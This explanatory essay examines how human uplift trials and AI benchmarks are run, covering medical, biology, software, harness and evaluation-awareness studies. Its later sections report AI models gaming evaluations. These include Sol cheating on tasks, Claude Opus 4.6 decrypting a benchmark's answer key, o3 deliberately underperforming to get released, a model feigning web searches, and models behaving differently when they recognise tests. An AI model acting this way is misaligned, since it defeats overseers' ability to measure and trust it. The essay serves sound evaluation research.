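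In many conversations the model mentioned the right condition. The researchers write in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants didn't always notice it, or remember it when they gave their final answer. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that users often no longer considered it a real possibility by the end of the chat. The models often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users struggled to tell them apart.

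These losses multiply. Suppose users pass on enough facts in 70% of conversations, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users put that condition in their final answer 52% of the time. If nobody reaches the right answer any other way, the success rate is

$$0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.52 \approx 0.35.$$

These figures are invented, but they show why a better-informed model might hardly help. If the model always named the right condition, the success rate would rise only to 36%. If users kept the right condition 80% of the time instead of 52%, the success rate would rise to 53%.

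As a test of theory, the trial counts against the idea that people misjudge symptoms mainly because they lack medical knowledge, and that a model with that knowledge will solve the problem. If that were true, the chatbot users should have done better than the control group. The trial doesn't show which loss mattered most, because the researchers read the transcripts afterwards and didn't vary how much users disclosed or how the model presented its advice. An experimenter could test one explanation by giving a random half of the users a checklist of facts to mention.

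For a population estimate, the trial has a better sample of people than most AI studies, though online volunteers may differ from other adults in how they use computers. Its sample of medical problems is much weaker. The ten scenarios did not come from questions that people bring to chatbots, and recruiting more participants wouldn't fix this. The Decoder also points out that participants acted out scripted illnesses. People who are really ill don't have to remember their symptoms from a text, but they may be too tired or frightened to read a long reply. The 34.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often people get the right diagnosis when they ask a chatbot about their own symptoms.

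### Biology in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a commentary published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The commentary's writer helped run the laboratory trial that followed. The organisers wanted to know whether a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them.

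In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without a teacher. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

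Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing or greatly increasing the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12% (a doubling of the odds).

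The other outcomes mostly favoured the models:

- On four of the five individual tasks, a higher share of people with models succeeded, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.
- In cell culture, the success rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, and people with models succeeded about six days earlier.
- When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, people with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

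After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is an estimate for a population of tasks, but it is based on five that the researchers chose. It applies to other laboratory work only as far as that work resembles those five tasks.

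The trial's headline result is also less decisive as a test of mechanism than it seems. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core sequence. Only 5.2% did, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%, so that prediction clearly failed. But the same forecasters had predicted 12% for people without models, which was also too high, so they may mainly have underestimated how hard the work was. The benefit they expected from AI, a ratio of 27 to 12 or about 2.3, is within the trial's interval for that ratio.

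Hong and colleagues suggest that strong benchmark scores didn't lead to obvious success partly because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas beginners may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. On one task, the models often gave incorrect details. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct about as often. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

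Another possibility is that participants didn't use the models well. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But the cell culture results don't show whether heavier use helped, because the interval around the odds ratio of 1.39 is wide, from 0.71 to 2.73.

As a population estimate, the result applies most directly to people like these volunteers, who were mostly students, had eight weeks free and were paid by the hour. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate of risk. A worst-case estimate would need a separate argument about malicious users and the tools they might build.

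The METR commentary describes the trial as valuable partly because it established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. However, it notes that developers usually have days or a few weeks between training a model and planning its release, and that four leading models came out while this trial was running. It therefore proposes a trial about every six months to check the benchmarks, which developers would still run on each new model.

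Staff time was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, while its cost of \$1.9 million fell between the estimated costs of two biology benchmarks, \$0.4 million and \$2.9 million. The commentary also warns that such trials may underestimate what people will eventually achieve, because users take time to learn and other companies build tools around a model after its release. The author helped to run the trial and so isn't a neutral judge of its value, but these reasons for caution also apply to the other studies of AI users.

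### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer benefit from using AI models when novices did all the work on a computer. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition, participants could use several models, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other, they could use only the internet.

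Novices with models were right a little over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices without them. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the accuracy rates is about 3.4.

The trial had 57 participants. Ten with no scientific or technical background answered the written questions, alternating between conditions from one task to the next instead of being assigned at random. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one longer task in a randomly assigned condition. The trial is reasonable evidence that models can help beginners with written biology problems. It can't give a precise estimate for beginners in general, because it tested only ten of them, however many questions they answered.

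Novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices averaged 25% and a model alone averaged 49%. On a set of laboratory questions, the averages were 42% and 61%. These model scores appear to come from whichever model did best on each test, which makes the comparison a little unfair, since novices couldn't know in advance which model to trust. On a third test, novices matched the models' average of 41%.

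On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This is weak evidence that a person and a model can correct each other's mistakes, because a few participants found the questions online and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that benchmark early as a result.

People who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Some users may therefore have lost marks by rejecting correct answers, much as the medical participants did. But the researchers didn't vary deference at random, and people may have deferred more on questions that the models found easy.

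The two biology studies used models of about the same age and compared them with the internet. In the written tests, users could copy a model's answer into the answer box, whereas in the laboratory they had to carry out the advice by hand. This probably explains much of the difference in results, but the studies also had different participants, tasks and scoring. A better test would give the same novices a written version and a physical version of each task.

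### Software development

Programmers seem well placed to benefit from AI because they can run the code a model writes and see whether it works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

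In a trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their code and the size of the projects.

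As a mechanism test, the trial refutes the idea that a model with high scores on programming benchmarks will speed up any programmer. It gives weaker support to the five explanations, because the researchers drew them from surveys, recordings and comparisons within a small sample. Early evidence suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often produce the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the projects required, omissions that a benchmark would not detect if it checked only whether the code ran.

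As a population estimate, the 19% applies to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains for developers who start a small project or work on unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) reported a follow-up that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval |
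|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means that developers finished sooner. The change from +19% to −18% may not reflect rapid progress, because the later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR also considers them unreliable because developers had become less willing to work without AI.

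Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial because it would make them do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them.

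Suppose a developer spends half the week on tasks where AI saves 10% of the time and half on tasks where it saves 60%, for an average saving of 35%. If the developer withholds every task of the second kind from the trial, it will estimate a saving of 10%, however many developers METR recruits. The trial then measures the effect only on tasks that people are still willing to do without AI. Reweighting can't recover the true figure, because the withheld tasks had no chance of entering the trial.

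METR thinks this selection probably hides part of the benefit, so its estimate is likely to be a lower bound. That is plausible, but it assumes developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. In the original trial, they expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Some may now be withholding tasks because AI makes them more pleasant rather than faster. Some developers in the follow-up also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

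METR's possible remedies all have drawbacks. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to accept the rules. Researchers could set fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding any, but the tasks would no longer be the developers' own work. They could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would help with the choice of tasks, but it would probably drive away even more people who dislike working without AI. It would also need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

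### Should these studies test hypotheses at all?

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, came to think that studies of AI users should describe behaviour instead of testing whether AI had an effect. They had run a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which they asked ten employees without laboratory experience to complete a three-day biology procedure. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five could use only the internet.

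Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, as did one of those without it. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without o1, a random split would put at least three of them in the o1 group 26% of the time. The result also depends on how success is defined. The paper's table lists four successes with o1 and three without after two attempts, but a final laboratory check confirmed only three and two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so none of these counts measures what people could do without that help.

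Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a conventional hypothesis test doesn't make sense because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each stage and how they respond to the AI. In earlier sessions, people using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice were often told to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A table of successes and failures wouldn't show this error, which tells designers what to fix. They also say that regulators don't currently use such studies to make a single yes-or-no decision, and that AI systems change too fast for anyone to run a large trial on each one.

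There is a good case for detailed observation. In the Oxford trial, the success rates alone couldn't show that users were dropping correct diagnoses. In the Boston trial, hardly anyone finished, so the primary outcome provided very little information, and the 22 recorded steps provided more.

Describing how people use an AI doesn't show what would have happened without it, and people's impressions are a poor substitute for a comparison group. Someone who interviewed the developers in METR's first trial would have wrongly concluded that AI saved them about a fifth of their time. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random, so that aptitude and motivation don't systematically favour one group.

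Some decisions depend on whether AI has an effect and how large it is. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. A developer making such a decision needs an estimate and its margin of error. It doesn't have to label the result "significant" or "not significant", and when the sample is small, leaving out that label is better than giving up the comparison.

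Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves propose running large studies to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning those points into benchmarks. This would require a series of hypothesis tests or estimates comparing people with and without AI at each step. They also favour larger samples where possible, and suggest at least 100 people in the AI group to detect something that happens about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, the chance of seeing it at least once is only 63% ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). A study of ten people can reveal unexpected problems, but it can't rule out rare successes.

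### What the interaction adds

Interaction between a person and a model introduces error that neither benchmarks nor tests of unaided people measure. This error is the difference between what the model would produce from a clear, complete request and what the person ends up with.

Evaluators have no standard adjustment for the gap between a model's results alone and its users' results. Users of the medical chatbots achieved at most 36% of the models' own success rate at naming conditions. In the computer-based biology study, novices achieved about 51% of the best model's score on one test and 70% on another, and matched the models' average on a third. These ratios come from different tasks and scoring rules, but they vary too much for a firm to apply any one of them to its own benchmark. For the same reason, METR's proposed trials can validate the benchmarks that developers use between trials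 only if each benchmark has a trial on similar work.

A firm also cannot assume that a person with a model will do at least as well as a person without one. Access to a model made people worse at naming medical conditions and slowed the developers in METR's first trial, though it made people better at answering written biology questions.

The remedy depends on where the error arises. Medical users often dropped a correct diagnosis from the model, so they might have done better by relying on it more. The developers spent time checking and repairing suggestions, and might have done better by asking for fewer. Training could help people tell these cases apart. If it does, a firm would need to reweight a trial's results to match its own staff's skill with AI, but no trial here precisely estimates the effect at each skill level. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience with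 language models changed the benefit, though they could check this only for cell culture.

### What newer models may have changed

The models in these trials date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may cause fewer of these errors. A medical chatbot that asks good questions could draw out what a user doesn't know to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with models chosen to approximate the everyday versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Doctors wrote four cases that began with a vague message and revealed a danger later. In one, a person who thinks they have food poisoning turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped their insulin.

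In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When Hua and colleagues repeated the test and instructed the model to ask about urgent symptoms first, this number fell to zero. The instruction was the only difference between the two conditions, so it probably caused the change, although the researchers ran each case only once per model and condition. This suggests that developers could reduce some interaction errors without giving a model more medical knowledge.

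Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to the food-poisoning case. None did without it. Hua and colleagues also cite a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, in which the product advised getting a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in more than half of the emergencies. So newer systems can still give bad advice even when no user has misunderstood them.

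No real patients took part in the new tests. Most of the conversations followed a fixed script that revealed the danger whether or not the chatbot asked about it. In 12 more, another AI model played the patient and answered whatever the chatbot asked, which is a fairer test of the chatbot's questions. But a simulated patient won't stop reading because it feels sick, as a real one might. The Oxford researchers also tried simulated users, and found that these did better than real people and didn't accurately reflect how people behaved.

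Developers of medical chatbots use simulated patients to test a new version before anyone relies on it. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes such tests for services in Kenya, South Africa and India, with simulated users based on real conversations. It acknowledges that real conversations are longer and more varied, and that developers still need to monitor a service after release.

Based on interviews, METR believes that AI probably speeds up software developers more than it did in early 2025. That would make sense if agents now complete more of a task without help, because people would have fewer chances to leave something out or misread a reply. But people still have to describe the task and check the result, and checking may take longer as agents produce more work at a time. To estimate the net effect, researchers need a comparison that includes the people and tasks missing from METR's follow-up.

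## Do results survive a change of tools, scoring or test conditions?

Scores can also change a great deal when no user is involved and the model and tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and an AI system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

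### What the two harnesses changed

Models like Astra produce private reasoning before they choose a move. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards that reasoning after each move, so the model keeps only what it writes in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models to retain the private reasoning and condense the record of a game when it gets too long.

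ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a very large difference to Astra's results in the Standard runs but almost none with the adapter. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. At maximum effort, they cost about \$17,000, compared with about \$26,000 for the Standard runs.

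OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two memory features. Without them, the model had to work out the game afresh before every move, and its oldest moves were dropped from the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its explanation. The published comparisons change both features at once, so they don't show how much each contributes.

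The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do. It refutes the theory that Astra can't work out the rules of unfamiliar games, whereas failures with the Standard harness could come from Astra losing its earlier reasoning. The 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize chose that condition because models from every company can use the same simple interface, and because it believes a truly general AI should succeed this way. But the people who set the human baseline didn't lose their train of thought between moves, so in that respect the adapter gives a fairer comparison with them.

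The adapter's result is also closer to what many customers will get, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. A company that connects Astra to its own software without those features may get results closer to those in the Standard condition. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the model will succeed at a customer's work, because customers rarely use it for puzzle games with fixed rules.

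The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but the other 37 points in Astra's 99.9% came from changing the harness.

### How much harnesses matter on other tests

Harnesses also affect scores on ordinary work. In an example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that researchers often present as a meaningful advance in a model.

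Stronger models might depend less on their harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, GPT-4o's scores on software repairs range from 23.2% to 38.8%, while Claude Opus's range from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the survey combines Opus 4 with Opus 4.5, so the Opus range may reflect differences between the models as well as the harnesses. Yet Astra, which is much newer than either GPT-4o or Opus, gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3.

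Some of the reported differences are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 27 points, which is only four tasks, and repeating one test with nothing changed moved the score by two tasks.

A larger study found a smaller effect. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), researchers ran three open models on 642 software tasks with three harnesses. The choice of model accounted for 2.7% of the variance in success and the choice of harness for 0.3%. These shares sound negligible because most of the variance comes from differences between tasks and from chance. If about half of all attempts succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical difference from the average of

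$$\sqrt{0.003 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.027,$$

or nearly 3 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the choice of model. One model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one harness than with the others. The harness also affected cost. Another model, Kimi K3, processed twice as much text per solved task with one harness as with another, which matters to a customer who pays by the amount of text.

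Changing the harness can change how models rank as well as their scores, which matters to a buyer who only wants to know which model is best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between different harnesses' rankings of the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing published research and 0.15 for one on using websites. Both estimates are imprecise, but their 95% intervals don't overlap. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 harnesses in which rankings stayed stable even though scores became harder to predict. Rankings from one harness are therefore safe to use with another only if someone has checked that they hold for that kind of task.

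### When a failure counts against a capability

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators didn't elicit it. One legitimate success shows that a model can do the task, but a failure is good evidence of inability only if the evaluators made a serious effort to elicit the ability. There is no agreed standard for how much effort is enough.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a harness and fix failures caused by the set-up. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. This is sensible because the final tasks play no part in the tuning, so a better score on them can't come from fitting the harness to them.

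Evaluators who want to estimate what a population of users will get from a model need to match the level of elicitation those users will manage. If an expert spends two weeks adjusting a harness and the customers will type their requests into a chat window, the expert's result overestimates what the customers will get. It may still be the right result for deciding whether a determined attacker could misuse the model.

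### Three ways to count cheating

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve relating an AI system's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the AI can work.

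A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks and software used to measure it. When METR (2026) re-measured existing models in January with new tasks and testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March, so the exact percentages may differ.

The scoring rule made a much larger difference in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

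| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluators leave those tasks out and 80% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length therefore seem to be beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two. Because few tasks are this long, a handful of scoring decisions can move the whole curve.

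METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capability. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, much as METR's trial with software developers lost the tasks that people wouldn't do without AI. The highest figure is also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable.

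METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response.

Counting cheating as failure is usually the right rule for a customer, because code that only appears to work is no use, and may be worse than an obvious failure if nobody notices. But the 11.3-hour figure doesn't apply directly to customers' projects. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, and customers will word theirs differently.

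### Passing the tests and pleasing the maintainers

An automatic score can be too high even when the model hasn't cheated. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A program counts a solution as correct if the changed code passes a set of tests. In March, METR (2026) compared those scores with the judgement of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts.

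The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the models' automatic scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment.

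Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests that a project would normally require, which favoured the models.

The models had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better elicitation could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study still shows that the automatic score is a poor estimate of how often these projects could accept a model's first attempt. It covers three projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

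Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but it may be more common on other benchmarks.

### When a model recognises a test

A test may also give a misleading result because the model recognises it as a test. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking a model whether a conversation came from a test or by looking for signs of it in the reasoning the model writes unprompted.

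*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real conversations. It measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies with several closed models in the study, the newest of those scored highest. In a 2025 study that used different conversations, the best of nine models scored 0.83.

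Models mention tests far less often than they can identify them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving anyone:

| GPT-5.2 | Alignment tests | Capability tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
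| Labelled as a test when asked | Almost 100% | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoned unprompted that this was an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0% | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about grading or monitoring | 62–76% | 0.8–29% | 0.12% |

That row counts only reasoning about alignment tests, so the zero for capability tests doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 failed to recognise them. When asked, the model seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

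How often models recognise a test without being prompted varies widely between models and tests. Li and colleagues cite 2025 reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs on some alignment tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. OpenAI found that the rate for o3 rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its training. On a different kind of task, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models had rates below 5% in every condition. All these rates may underestimate recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

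### Does recognition change behaviour?

Some of the best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from changing a model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic did this to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the change may have affected more than recognition. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got higher safety scores.

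Other results point to a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which mentioning a test made little difference to their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising tests and behaving differently, although it examined behaviour closely in just one open model. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Opus 4.8. The effect seems to depend on the model and the situation, so evaluators can't assume they know how large it will be in a new model. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

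Recognising a test usually affects capability scores less, because knowing that a question comes from a mathematics exam doesn't help a model solve it. But it can distort a score if the model then looks for the answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how the model identified a web-research test called BrowseComp and obtained the answers. After an improved check found 11 unintended solutions, Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still got eight of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Cheating can matter far more when a few hard tasks determine the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

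A model could also do badly on purpose. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored high, and the released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of runs. Ordinary capability tests don't contain such a warning, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models deliberately do badly on them.

A model's ability to recognise tests is a more basic problem for claims about its behaviour in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.02% of tests. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, users will see misbehaviour in 1.9% of conversations, or 95 times as often. Running more of the same tests would make the evaluators' estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

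### Choosing the conditions

A mechanism test can use conditions that no customer will meet, as long as the theory explains why those conditions suit the test. A researcher who thinks Astra depends on its earlier reasoning should remove that reasoning, keep everything else the same and see whether the score falls. If the claim is about the model in general, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing the model with several harnesses, so that nobody mistakes an advantage of one harness for a property of the model.

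An estimate for a user population requires tests with the same harness, time and spending limits, and safeguards that users will have. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test with difficult or impossible tasks. That figure is evidence of the model's tendencies and of what could happen if the safeguards failed, but it doesn't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour with the safeguards on.

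To reproduce the conditions of use before a model's release, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. The researchers also used this method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, and fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates in real use.

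Across several releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in prohibited content, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model. The forecasts also don't cover business accounts or conversations with attached files, because the data excluded both.

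The researchers' largest error was in predicting how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

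## What can be concluded about users who cannot be recruited or do not exist yet?

OpenAI could forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour in use because it had real conversations to replay. Many safety decisions concern people who have left no such records. A developer may want to know what a terrorist could do with a new model, but it can't recruit terrorists for a trial. It may also want to know what ordinary users will be able to do in two years, with more practice and better tools, but nobody can sample those users today.

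People able and willing to cause mass harm are also very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks hardly ever happen, and that people with the motive seldom also have the expertise and resources. Even a large random sample of the public would probably include nobody with all three. Researchers therefore study proxy participants, who stand in for the people they can't recruit, and have to argue that the results also apply to those people.

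### What researchers report from inside these trials

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led from RAND, reports on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Six were about biology, and seven included some attempt to measure worst-case misuse. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most used convenience samples, made up of whoever the researchers could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations.

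The interviewees were a convenience sample too. Only 16 of the 53 people approached took part, and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews are good evidence that certain problems occur, but not of how common they are.

People who stand in for attackers in a study differ from them in motives, incentives and constraints. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a small trial by Anthropic in which two groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Researchers may need proxies even for law-abiding users, because recruiting the users themselves can be too expensive. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers' time costs too much.

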